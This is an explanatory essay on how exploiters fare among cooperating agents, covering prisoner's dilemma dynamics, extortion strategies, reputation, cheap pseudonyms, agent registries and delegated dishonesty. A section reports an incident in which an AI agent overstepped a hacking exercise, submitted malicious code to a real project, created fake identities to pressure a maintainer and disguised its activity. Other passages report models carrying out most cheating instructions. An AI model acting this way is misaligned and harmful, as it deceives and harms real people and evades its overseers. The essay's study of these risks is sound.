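Contracts and mediators make exploitation unprofitable by design. It can also become unprofitable without them, because exploiters use up the partners they profit from. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a type's fitness depends on how common it and the other types are. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, this usually defeats simple exploiters if matches are long and enough other players retaliate. Exploiters can last much longer if new victims keep arriving, or if they exploit only players who don't retaliate.

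### What an exploiter earns as its victims disappear

Suppose each round of a match has a 10% chance of being the last, so matches average 10 rounds, and the population contains always-defect, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat players. An always-defect player earns an average of 50 points from an always-cooperate player, 14 from tit-for-tat and 10 from another defector. Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate players earn 30 from each other and from their own type, but against a defector tit-for-tat earns 9 and always-cooperate earns nothing.

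When each type makes up a third of the population, defectors average 24.7 points a match, tit-for-tat players 23 and unconditional cooperators 20, so the defectors' share grows. If instead 45% of players are defectors, 45% play tit-for-tat and 10% are unconditional cooperators, defectors average only 15.8 points, below both tit-for-tat players at 20.6 and unconditional cooperators at 16.5. The strategies are the same in both populations, but in the second the defectors meet far fewer unconditional cooperators, the opponents they score most against.

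The next table follows the population from equal thirds, using proportional reproduction.

| Generation | Always-defect | Always-cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 22.6 |
| 4 | 41% | 20% | 39% | 19.9 |
| 8 | 31% | 14% | 55% | 21.3 |
| 12 | 11% | 13% | 75% | 26.5 |
| 16 | 2% | 14% | 84% | 29.3 |

Defectors peak in generation 4 and fall below 1% by generation 18, so ruthlessness would appear to win if the tournament stopped after four generations.

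Exploiters fall behind tit-for-tat when they run out of unconditional cooperators while enough reciprocators remain. Compared with tit-for-tat, always-defect earns 20 points more from an unconditional cooperator, 1 point more from a defector and 16 points less from a tit-for-tat player. Having many defectors around lowers everyone's score, but it doesn't put defectors behind tit-for-tat. With no unconditional cooperators left, tit-for-tat needs just over one seventeenth of the population, or about 6%, to outgrow always-defect.

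### How long matches have to be

Whether reciprocators can resist an exploiter depends on the termination probability, p. An average match lasts 1/p rounds. In a population of tit-for-tat players, each therefore earns 3/p points a match. A lone defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 4 + 1/p. The population resists the defector if

3/p ≥ 4 + 1/p

which simplifies to p ≤ 0.5. There is an easy way to see why. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points immediately. The harshest possible punishment, mutual defection for the rest of the match, costs 2 points in each remaining round. Punishment can therefore deter defection only if at least one more round is likely on average.

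At a 75% termination probability, a tit-for-tat player in a population of tit-for-tat players earns 4 points a match, while a lone defector earns 5.33. Always-defect also outscores tit-for-tat in any mixture of the two. An exploitative strategy was therefore bound to win Payne and Alloui-Cros's 75% tournament, whichever model family played it. Gemini's numbers stopped growing once the cooperators were gone, but they didn't collapse, because no reciprocators were left to outscore it.

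Tit-for-tat resists always-defect up to a termination probability of 50%, but it resists a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating only up to one third. The alternating player gets 5 and 0 points in turn, which beats steady cooperation above that threshold. Grim trigger, which defects forever after the other player's first defection, resists both exploiters up to 50%.

A forgiving strategy can lose even more to a defector. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4 defected after an opponent exploited it but cooperated again after a round of mutual defection. It kept to this strategy even when each round had a 50% chance of being the last. Against this strategy, a player who always defects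 would get 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. In matches averaging 10 rounds, that comes to 31.1 points, slightly more than the 30 that two players using the forgiving strategy would each earn against each other.

Claude's strategy nevertheless won 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated among the five models' strategies. Those models almost always opened with cooperation, so a strategy lost little by forgiving them. A strategy that does well against them could still lose ground if a persistent defector joined.

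### HARRINGTON's rise and fall

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a program that prospered like the defectors in the table, then died out. HARRINGTON came eighth in his second tournament and was the only one of the top fifteen programs that would defect first. In his simulation of later generations, the programs ranked in the bottom third had almost disappeared by generation 50. HARRINGTON kept growing until about generation 200, because it could still exploit some of the weaker programs. As these died out, it could no longer keep up with the successful cooperative programs, and by generation 1,000 it was extinct. Axelrod added no new programs during the simulation, so nothing replaced the weaker programs it had exploited.

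HARRINGTON may have been stronger than its original ranking suggests. For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code working again and ran the contest 25,000 times. HARRINGTON finished fifth overall and won 2.3% of the reruns, while tit-for-tat won 63%. The researchers did not repeat the simulation of later generations, so the evidence for HARRINGTON's extinction is still Axelrod's single run.

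The original contest was also unusually favorable to tit-for-tat. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, no original entry finished higher than 16th. Researchers had trained most of the leading strategies by machine learning. These cooperated strongly with each other but apparently exploited weaker opponents.

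Exploiters may not destroy themselves if they choose their victims selectively. HARRINGTON depended on its victims because it did worse than its rivals against strong players. A more selective exploiter could defect only against players who never retaliate. When its victims disappeared, it would lose a bonus but still earn about 3 points a round by cooperating with its peers. Axelrod found that no program in his second tournament could exploit the weak without losing too many points against other players. Some newer strategies seem to manage it, although a round-robin with a fixed list of players can't show how they would do once the weak ones were gone.

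Language models might be good at this kind of selection, since they can reason about what sort of opponent they face. But the models in the 2025 tournaments were not very good at it. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the 10% tournament, averaged 37.7 points a match against win-stay-lose-shift and only 21.9 against grim trigger. It still defected in about 30% of its moves against grim trigger, where a single defection ends cooperation for good. (Match lengths were random and there were only 20 matches of each kind, so luck explains some of the gap.)

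### Extortion wins matches but loses populations

A cleverer exploiter can guarantee that it never scores below its opponent in the long run. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist and need to remember only the previous round. They belong to a class called zero-determinant strategies, which fix a relationship between the two players' scores whatever the opponent does. The extortionate ones enforce

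own score − 1 = χ × (opponent's score − 1)

where scores are averages per round over a very long match, 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (chi) is a number greater than 1 that the extortioner chooses.

One extortionate strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the opponent exploits it, 7/26 after it exploits the opponent, and 0 after mutual defection. Against an unconditional cooperator, it cooperates in 64% of rounds and earns 3.73 points a round, while the cooperator earns 1.91. The cooperator gets 0.91 more than it would from mutual defection, and the extortioner gets 2.73 more, which is three times as much. The cooperator can't raise its own score by defecting more often, so a player who cares only about points will accept this split.

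Extortioners score poorly once they are common. When two of them meet, each tries to force its own gain above 1 point a round to be three times the other's. Both can succeed only if both gains are zero, so each earns 1 point a round. An extortioner also earns 1 point a round against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat enforces equal scores. Two tit-for-tat players, by contrast, earn 3 points a round each.

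In a population of extortioners, an unconditional cooperator can have the highest total score even though it loses every match. Suppose one cooperator and five extortioners all play one another. The cooperator gains 0.91 points a round above the mutual-defection payoff in each of its five matches, or 4.55 in total. Each extortioner gains 2.73 from the cooperator and nothing from the other four extortioners.

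In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found the same pattern with a related coercive strategy, which holds its opponent's score at 2. It beats win-stay-lose-shift by 2.45 points to 2 in every long match. But win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 each when they meet one another, and they drove the coercive strategy to extinction even when it began with 90% of the population.

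In larger populations, extortion can help cooperation get started. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated populations that could otherwise stay stuck in mutual defection for a long time. An extortioner earns as much as the defectors around it, so its type can spread by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay-lose-shift replaces the extortioners. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, found that extortion can play a similar role, which they call a "Trojan horse", among players who interact only with their neighbours.

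The strategies that do best are almost the reverse of extortion. When two players score less than they would by both cooperating, a generous zero-determinant player takes the larger share of the loss. If its opponent averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3, for example, the generous player might average 2. Although a generous player never outscores its opponent, *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy in all but the smallest populations.

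### Where extortion lasts

Small populations are the best-known exception. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortion persisted in populations of up to about 10. This is because a lone cooperator gains one unit from each extortioner, while each extortioner gains χ units from it, so the cooperator comes out ahead only if there are more than χ extortioners. With χ = 3 and two extortioners, the cooperator gains two units and each extortioner gains three. When agents in a very small group copy the top scorer, a strategy can spread by outscoring its neighbours, even if it lowers its own score. Qwen's free-riding could spread the same way within a single group of six. A specialised market with three or four suppliers might have the same problem.

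Exploiters can also last if they recognise and spare their own kind. Adami and Hintze gave their coercive strategy a tag, so that its players cooperated with each other and coerced everyone else. It could then displace always-defect if it started with just over 20% of the population. When the defectors also learned to cooperate among themselves, the coercive players had to start with more than 69%. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018), some trained strategies developed "handshakes", opening moves that let copies identify each other, and these strategies were the best at resisting invasion.

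A developer could give its commercial agents a shared identifier much more easily than a strategy can evolve a handshake. But rival agents could copy the identifier or refuse to deal with any agent that carries it.

The exception most like a market involves two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. Sellers' agents that extort buyers' agents don't have to play each other, so they can become common without lowering their own income. Hilbe and colleagues modelled this with host animals and the microbes living inside them. Neither side could extort the other when both adapted at the same speed, but when the hosts adapted more slowly, they learned to extort and took more than 90% of the gains on average.

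The side that adapts more slowly wins because extortion benefits an extortioner only while it sticks to that strategy. Its partners learn to cooperate fully, and it could then gain even more in the short run by always defecting. A population that quickly switches to always defecting loses its cooperative partners. So a hotel chain that keeps one hard bargaining policy for years might extort travellers whose agents adjust after every trip. But in the model the two sides keep dealing with each other, whereas travellers may be able to book elsewhere.

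### When new victims keep arriving

In a tournament, victims become scarce because low-scoring players leave fewer copies. But people don't disappear from a market after a bad purchase, and new customers keep arriving. Some will have no agent, or one that never retaliates.

Suppose that, in the earlier three-type example, newcomers keep the share of unconditional cooperators constant while always-defect and tit-for-tat compete for the rest of the population. The termination probability is still 10%.

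| Constant share of unconditional cooperators | Share of defectors needed to outgrow tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 94% |
| 10% | more than 73% |
| 20% | more than 52% |
| 30% | more than 31% |
| 45% | any |

A small inflow of newcomers is therefore not enough for rare exploiters to survive. But if more than four ninths of the population never retaliate, exploiters do better than reciprocators, no matter how rare exploiters are at first. The real threshold could be lower if exploiters can identify those who never retaliate, because the table assumes random encounters.

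One of the 2025 tournaments tested a mild version of this, where the researchers put a Random player back into the population of 24 in each phase. An exploiter can safely defect against Random, which never retaliates. Gemini finished with one more copy than in the comparable tournament without replacement, but the population tables in Payne and Alloui-Cros show that it already had the extra copy after the first phase, before any replacement player could have affected the scores. The Bayesian program and generous tit-for-tat gained more in later phases. This fits the table, since one easy target among 24 players is only about 4% of the population, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single run.

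Language-model agents are not necessarily easy to exploit. With neutral instructions, four of the five models tested by Pal and colleagues always defected after an opponent exploited them, and Llama 3.3 did so about three quarters of the time. A well-meaning principal can accidentally remove this protection. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o cooperated unconditionally when the researchers told them to accumulate many points but not to exploit, and four of the five models did so when told to "be a saint". Somebody who wants an honest agent should probably also tell it to stop cooperating with opponents that exploit it.

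Exploiters can do a lot of damage even where they eventually decline. In the example that began with equal thirds, the average score fell from 22.6 to 19.7 before it recovered, and unconditional cooperators permanently lost more than half their share. HARRINGTON's rise lasted far longer because its average score was within 2% of tit-for-tat's, and selection between such close scores is slow. If each generation corresponded to a company's quarterly review of its agents, 200 generations would take 50 years. With weekly reviews they would take about four years, which is still long enough for exploiters to bankrupt an honest supplier.

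The owner of a ruthless agent also doesn't have to fail when the agent's strategy does. All five models in the study by Pal and colleagues switched to defecting always, or almost always, when given one extra sentence with the instruction to exploit the other agent as much as possible. A company could add that sentence while victims were plentiful, delete it when profits fell, and keep the money it had made.

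## Whether reputation and the freedom to leave protect cooperative agents

Exploiters last longest where new victims keep arriving. Reputation could stop a cheat from finding new victims by warning strangers, and the freedom to leave a partner and look for another limits how much a cheat can take from each victim. Both can work, but reputation needs identities that are hard to replace, and the freedom to leave works best when a new partner is hard to find. Agent markets do not yet meet these conditions. In one public registry with more than 170,000 agents, anyone could push a typical agent's rating above 90 out of 100 for a few cents.

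### How reputation can make it pay to help strangers

Two players who never meet again can't punish each other. In 1998 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed how cooperation can survive anyway through indirect reciprocity, in which a player helps a stranger because others will then be more willing to help the helper.

Their argument uses the donor game. In each encounter, a donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b. Every player has an image score, which rises when it helps and falls when it refuses. Suppose that donors help unless they know the recipient has a bad score, and that they know the score with probability q. A player who always helps gains b − c for each time it gives and receives. A player who never helps pays nothing, but only uninformed donors help it, so it gains (1 − q)b. Helping is therefore better if

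qb > c

If the recipient gains twice what the donor gives up, donors need to know more than half of the records. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) points out that this gets harder in larger populations, where donors are less likely to know a new partner.

Image scoring can also let cheats return after they have disappeared. Without cheats, players who help everyone do just as well as players who check scores first, so they can become more common by chance until cheats can exploit them again. Theorists have found eight norms that avoid this when reputations are either good or bad. All eight require donors to refuse players with a bad reputation, and let a donor with a good reputation keep it after such a refusal.

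*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and found that those trained mainly to follow instructions were often reluctant to retaliate. A warning from a stranger may not help much if an agent keeps cooperating with a partner that is exploiting it. Reasoning models instead tended to pursue immediate payoffs, although a brief reminder to consider the total over all rounds made several of them reciprocate more.

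### Ten generations of donors

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop norms of indirect reciprocity on their own. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, started with 10 units each and played the donor game for 12 rounds. The donor chose how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Roles alternated, and no two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor directly.

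Donors saw a short history of earlier donations. If Ann was the recipient, the donor saw what share of her resources Ann had given to Bob in the previous round, what share Bob had given to Carol in the round before, and what share Carol had given in the round before that. The donor could therefore tell whether Ann had been stingy with a generous player or with another stingy one.

After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. The researchers showed the survivors' strategies and scores to six new agents and asked each to modify those strategies into its own. Each run lasted ten generations, and the researchers did five runs per model.

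| Model | Cooperation over ten generations | Yearly-style trend in share donated, best run | Encounters with punishment, when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Took off in three of five runs | +4.35% per generation | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Little overall change, with some rises and crashes | +1.23% per generation | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% per generation | 1.65% |

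The trend column gives the average change per generation in the share of resources that agents donated. The wealth charts in the shorter version that Vallinder and Hughes (2025) published run up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. If every donor gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units.

Claude's success depended partly on how generous its first generation was. In the two runs that failed, the first generation gave away 44% and 47% on average, and in the three that succeeded it gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs some minimum of initial generosity. This is plausible, but five runs are too few to establish it.

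It is also unclear how much of the rise came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The Price equation treats this difference as a change in the copies, not as selection. Selection did contribute, since it favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run and in only two of GPT-4o's. But part of the rise seems to have come from the model's own tendency to be generous.

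In another version, donors could spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini's agents ended up much poorer with this option because they punished so often. Claude's agents ended up richer, though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. That is about two to four punishments across five runs, each with ten generations playing 12 rounds in six pairs (3,600 encounters in total, or 7,200 counting both games each generation played). The threat of punishment may have been enough to make Claude's agents richer, or those five runs may have been luckier.

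Information about past behaviour had a clearer effect. When donors saw only the recipient's last move, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's small gains disappeared. In CoopEval, by contrast, fuller records led to less cooperation, possibly because its models had no successful strategies to inherit.

All three models are long superseded, and each population ran on a single model, so no exploitative model family could invade. GPT-4o's last place is also weak evidence about how related models would behave in other games, since the smaller GPT-4o mini was so trusting in Payne and Alloui-Cros's harshest tournament that it died out.

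### What free new identities cost

Agents in the donor game couldn't change their names, but online a cheat can often drop a name with a bad reputation and register a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how this affects cooperation.

In the model, strangers meet at random for single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what any name has done before. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

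Full cooperation is stable when names are permanent, because players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take the extra point and come back as a newcomer. Cheating therefore always earns more points than cooperating if everyone trusts newcomers.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player sometimes defects. The newcomer then loses 1 point instead of gaining 1, a difference of 2. Cheating brings only 1 extra point, so in a large population with few newcomers, established players need to defect against newcomers about half the time to cancel, on average, what a cheat gains before starting again as a newcomer.

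The same dues apply to honest newcomers. Their partners gain only part of what they lose, because the pair's total payoff falls from 2 points to 1. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the average payoff is about 95% of what full cooperation would bring, and if a fifth are replaced, about 89%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious, no stable arrangement does much better than distrusting all newcomers. Established players must be sufficiently better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers themselves. The least wasteful way to create that difference is to move points from newcomers to established players. A more lenient rule would distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated, but in a large population somebody cheats in nearly every round.

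The dues must also grow with the amount an agent could gain by cheating. If a new supplier's agent could take a $10,000 payment and disappear, starting again has to cost its owner about as much, and few honest small suppliers could afford that. Friedman and Resnick show that an entry fee can likewise keep poorer players out yet be too low to stop the richest from cheating.

They prefer "once-in-a-lifetime identifiers". An intermediary gives each person one name per marketplace, and encryption prevents it from knowing which name belongs to whom. People can still use ordinary names, but nobody cooperates with those who do. Tomašev and colleagues propose making agents' owners prove that they are unique humans, which would do something similar.

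An AI agent's behaviour can change even if its name is permanent. Its owner can keep the account and replace the model or the prompt behind it overnight, and the good record then describes an agent that no longer exists. So a reputation probably has to attach to the owner, who can be held accountable whichever model is running.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

Creating a convincing set of fake people used to take a person some effort. An agent can now do it as one step in a longer task, and in July 2026 one did so without being told to.

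The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise in a simulated network. It let them use the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code.

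When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, which is the move Friedman and Resnick worried about. Another agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

This was rare even under permissive conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, and AISI found them in only one of the 79 runs with other models. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a shopping agent would invent customers.

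Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this by replaying the situation in a simulation with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such additions, the model still attacked in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

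Explicit prohibitions therefore help a lot, but they are not completely reliable. Asking an agent whether it would do something harmful is a much poorer safeguard. Six of the seven models in these replays frequently attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, though this may be partly because it suspected it was in an alignment test.

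### Agent registries in 2026

ERC-8004, a standard for public registries on blockchains, is meant to give agents lasting records. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. It is designed to have one registry for identities, one for feedback, and one for independent checks of agents' work. Xiong and colleagues studied the first two on three blockchains up to May 13. The third was not yet running.

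| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as probable fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

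Owners aren't allowed to review their own agents, but they can get around this rule by opening a new wallet. Reviewers don't have to show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of feedback on each blockchain contained no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made any payment of the relevant kind during the study.

Small numbers of reviews make manipulation easy. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, then the number of perfect reviews it needs to reach a score of 90 is

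n × (90 − m) ÷ (100 − 90)

An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten more. The median agent needs just one.

Cheats can also ruin honest rivals' ratings, because the registry accepts almost any number as a score. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this, but a cheat could still control the median by supplying about half of the reviews.

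The figures for fake reviewers are estimates. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source, and unrelated people might share a source. But the largest groups also gave the same scores with the same labels to one agent after another, which looks automated. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in traceable payments, so the registry had hardly begun to attract serious business or fraud.

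The designers of ERC-8004 expected some of this, so their specification warns against averaging everyone's reviews and leaves it to buyers or outside services to decide which reviewers to trust. But Xiong and colleagues found that the system for rating reviewers did not exist yet.

Registered identities are also transferable, so a cheat could buy one with a good record. Friedman and Resnick discuss work by the economist Steven Tadelis suggesting that trade in names makes a good name less informative but not worthless, and that an owner who hopes to sell a name has a reason to maintain its good record until the sale.

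Even with an accurate score, a buyer doesn't know how much money to risk. *AgentValve* (2026) therefore limits payments according to how much trust other agents have extended. For example, if honest agents together extend $500 of credit to a group of accounts, adding a thousand fake accounts to the group doesn't raise that limit. This would limit losses without anyone having to identify the fake accounts. An honest newcomer would presumably start with very little credit, so this system too would put newcomers at a disadvantage.

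### When leaving hurts a cheat

A victim that can't warn anyone can still leave. With the usual payoffs, two cooperators who stay together earn 3 points a round each. A cheat earns 5 from a new partner, who then leaves, and the cheat needs s rounds to find the next one. Its average is

5 ÷ (1 + s)

which is below 3 only if s is more than two thirds of a round. A cheat that needs a full round to find each new victim averages 2.5 and would do better to cooperate. One that finds victims instantly averages 5.

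The longer cheating goes undetected, the longer the cheat's search for a new partner must take to make cheating unprofitable. If a victim needs d rounds to notice, the cheat collects 5 points in each of them, and the search must last more than 2d/3 rounds. For example, if a supplier's agent pads invoices for six months before anyone notices, the padding is unprofitable only if the supplier then needs more than four months to find its next customer.

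Reputation can slow a cheat's search for partners. Suppose each approach to a potential partner takes a tenth of a round, and a share r of potential partners recognise the cheat and refuse. The cheat then needs 1 ÷ (1 − r) approaches on average to find a partner, so cheating becomes unprofitable once more than 85% recognise the cheat. If an approach takes only a hundredth of a round, that threshold rises to 98.5%. Agents can contact each other much faster than people can, so a reputation system may have to be nearly perfect to protect agents, even where a mediocre one could protect people.

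Partners can also protect themselves without any records by starting small. Friedman and Resnick describe several economic models in which either side can leave at any time and new partners know nothing about each other's past. Cooperation survives in these models only if starting over carries a penalty, often a trial period with low stakes. If a first order is a tenth of the normal size, cheating on it brings in 0.5 points instead of 5, so a cheat that wants more has to behave well first.

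### Who is left looking for a partner

The formula above assumes that every new partner is a cooperator, which overstates how well cheats do. Cooperators who find each other stop looking for new partners, so cheats increasingly meet other cheats.

The next table shows how strong this effect can be when agents can find a new partner instantly and without penalty, cooperators leave anyone who cheats them, and two cooperators stay together for an average of ten rounds before something other than cheating separates them.

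| Cheats in the population | Cheats among those looking for a partner | Cheat's average per round | Cooperator's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 3.35 | 2.80 |
| 25% | 60% | 2.59 | 2.60 |
| 50% | 76% | 1.96 | 2.28 |
| 80% | 89% | 1.44 | 1.67 |
| 90% | 93% | 1.26 | 1.23 |

In an evenly split population, cheats would earn twice as much as cooperators if nobody could leave. The freedom to leave lets cooperators earn more than cheats, even though cheats never have to wait for a new partner. But cheats still do better than cooperators when cheats are rare, so exit doesn't eliminate them. If higher scorers multiply, a population that starts with a few cheats will end up with about a quarter cheats. Cooperation can't spread if fewer than about one player in ten cooperates, because cooperators rarely find each other.

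Cooperators' success depends heavily on how long honest partnerships last. If two cooperators stay together for only two rounds on average, cheats do better than cooperators however common cheats are. This is a problem for agents that shop around for every purchase. Each time a buyer's agent leaves an honest supplier to save a few cents, both return to the pool where cheats look for new partners.

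In 2004 Athena Aktipis simulated agents that always cooperated but walked away from any partner that defected, and found that this simple rule could compete with more complicated strategies. In 2008 John McNamara and colleagues let choosiness evolve alongside cooperation. Being choosy was an advantage only if individuals lived long enough to benefit from a better partner, and once many were choosy, being cooperative became an advantage too. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo analysed the option to leave in 2010 under the name "conditional dissociation".

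There is also good evidence from an experiment with 785 people in online networks, which David Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis published in 2011. In each round, a player could pay 50 units per neighbour to give every neighbour 100. Cooperation held up when players could reconsider 30% of their connections per round. It declined when they could reconsider only 10%, when the connections were fixed, and when the researchers reshuffled them at random. Players tended to drop defectors and connect with cooperators.

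Those players knew what the other person had done in the previous round when they decided whether to make or break a connection. The experiment therefore combined the freedom to leave with a small amount of reliable information about reputation, which is more than the ERC-8004 registries offered agents in May 2026.

There is much less evidence for language models. Payne and Alloui-Cros, Willis and colleagues, and the CoopEval researchers all assigned partners, so their results can't show whether models would leave a partner that cheats. In the contract-bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, the simulated client could choose its partner, but this gave it little protection because it had to choose before it could find out which bidder was honest.

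## What the people who deploy agents ask for and can see

A cheated partner can leave or complain, but an agent's principal can often stop the cheating by changing a line in the agent's instructions. Principals will do this only if they notice the behaviour and dislike it, and the evidence on both points is discouraging. In experiments, most people asked for some cheating when they could give a machine a goal rather than specify each lie. Most people whose agents got worse prices couldn't tell. Harsh instructions often earn less than the principals who write them expect, but a principal who looks at the wrong figures may not notice the shortfall.

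### Why a decent principal might send a tough agent

A principal who isn't ruthless may still want a ruthless agent. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to concede. One way to do this is to send an agent whose instructions are hard to change.

Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $60. If the seller's agent can't go below $55, and the buyer knows this, the buyer does best to pay $55. But if the buyer has also sent an agent, and it can't go above $45, there is no sale, even though the buyer and seller would both have accepted $50.

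Economists call this strategic delegation. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied owners of competing firms who choose how to pay their managers. When firms compete over how much to produce, each owner does best by rewarding the manager for extra output more than its effect on profit would justify. The manager then produces more aggressively than the owner would.

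Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 a unit, and the market price is 100 minus their total output. An owner can add a sales bonus to the manager's pay, and chooses the bonus that earns the firm the most profit.

| Who offers a sales bonus | Output of A and B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 and 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Only A | 30 and 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
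| Both | 24 and 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

A's bonus works because B expects A's manager to produce much more, so B cuts its own output. When both owners offer a bonus, both earn less than if neither had, so the choice of agent is a social dilemma. Customers benefit because the price falls from 60 to 52.

The advantage depends on B knowing about the bonus. If B didn't know and kept making 20 units, A's 30 units would push the price down to 50 and A would earn only 300. An AI agent's prompt is normally private, so a tough prompt provides this advantage only if the agent's conduct or reputation convinces the other side that it is tough.

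Delegation can also favour gentler agents. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms sell slightly different products and compete on price, owners give managers incentives that count an extra sale as worth less than the profit it brings. The managers then keep prices high, so rivals can safely raise theirs. Owners earn more as a result, and customers pay higher prices.

### What people request when a machine will do the cheating

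People may also delegate dishonesty because delegating feels less like lying. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a standard task in which participants see ten die rolls and report each result. They earn the number they report in cents, whatever the die showed. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting would earn 35 cents and always reporting six would earn 60.

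Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others gave instructions to a simple program in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports | About 50% |
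| A program given a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second study, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues think that giving a machine examples or goals makes cheating easier because the person never has to tell it exactly how to cheat.

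The 15% figure is close to the one in seven that random choices would produce, since the dial had seven settings and only the one furthest towards accuracy counted as honest. But random choices can't explain the whole pattern. The people who used examples or goals also chose full cheating over partial cheating more often, and the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of counting honest people.

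Language models take written instructions, so the researchers also asked 390 people to write some for human and machine agents. By their own account, the participants asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions. They asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. These instructions are probably a better guide than the dial to what people type into an agent, but a prompt can be vague too. "Get me the best price you can" leaves the method open, much as turning the dial to profit does.

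The agents themselves differed much more. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Human agents often refused, even though refusing cost them money.

Köbis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a task in which people declared income and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. So even if people ask machines to cheat no more often than they ask humans, they will get more cheating from the machines. These models are outdated, though, and newer ones may refuse more often.

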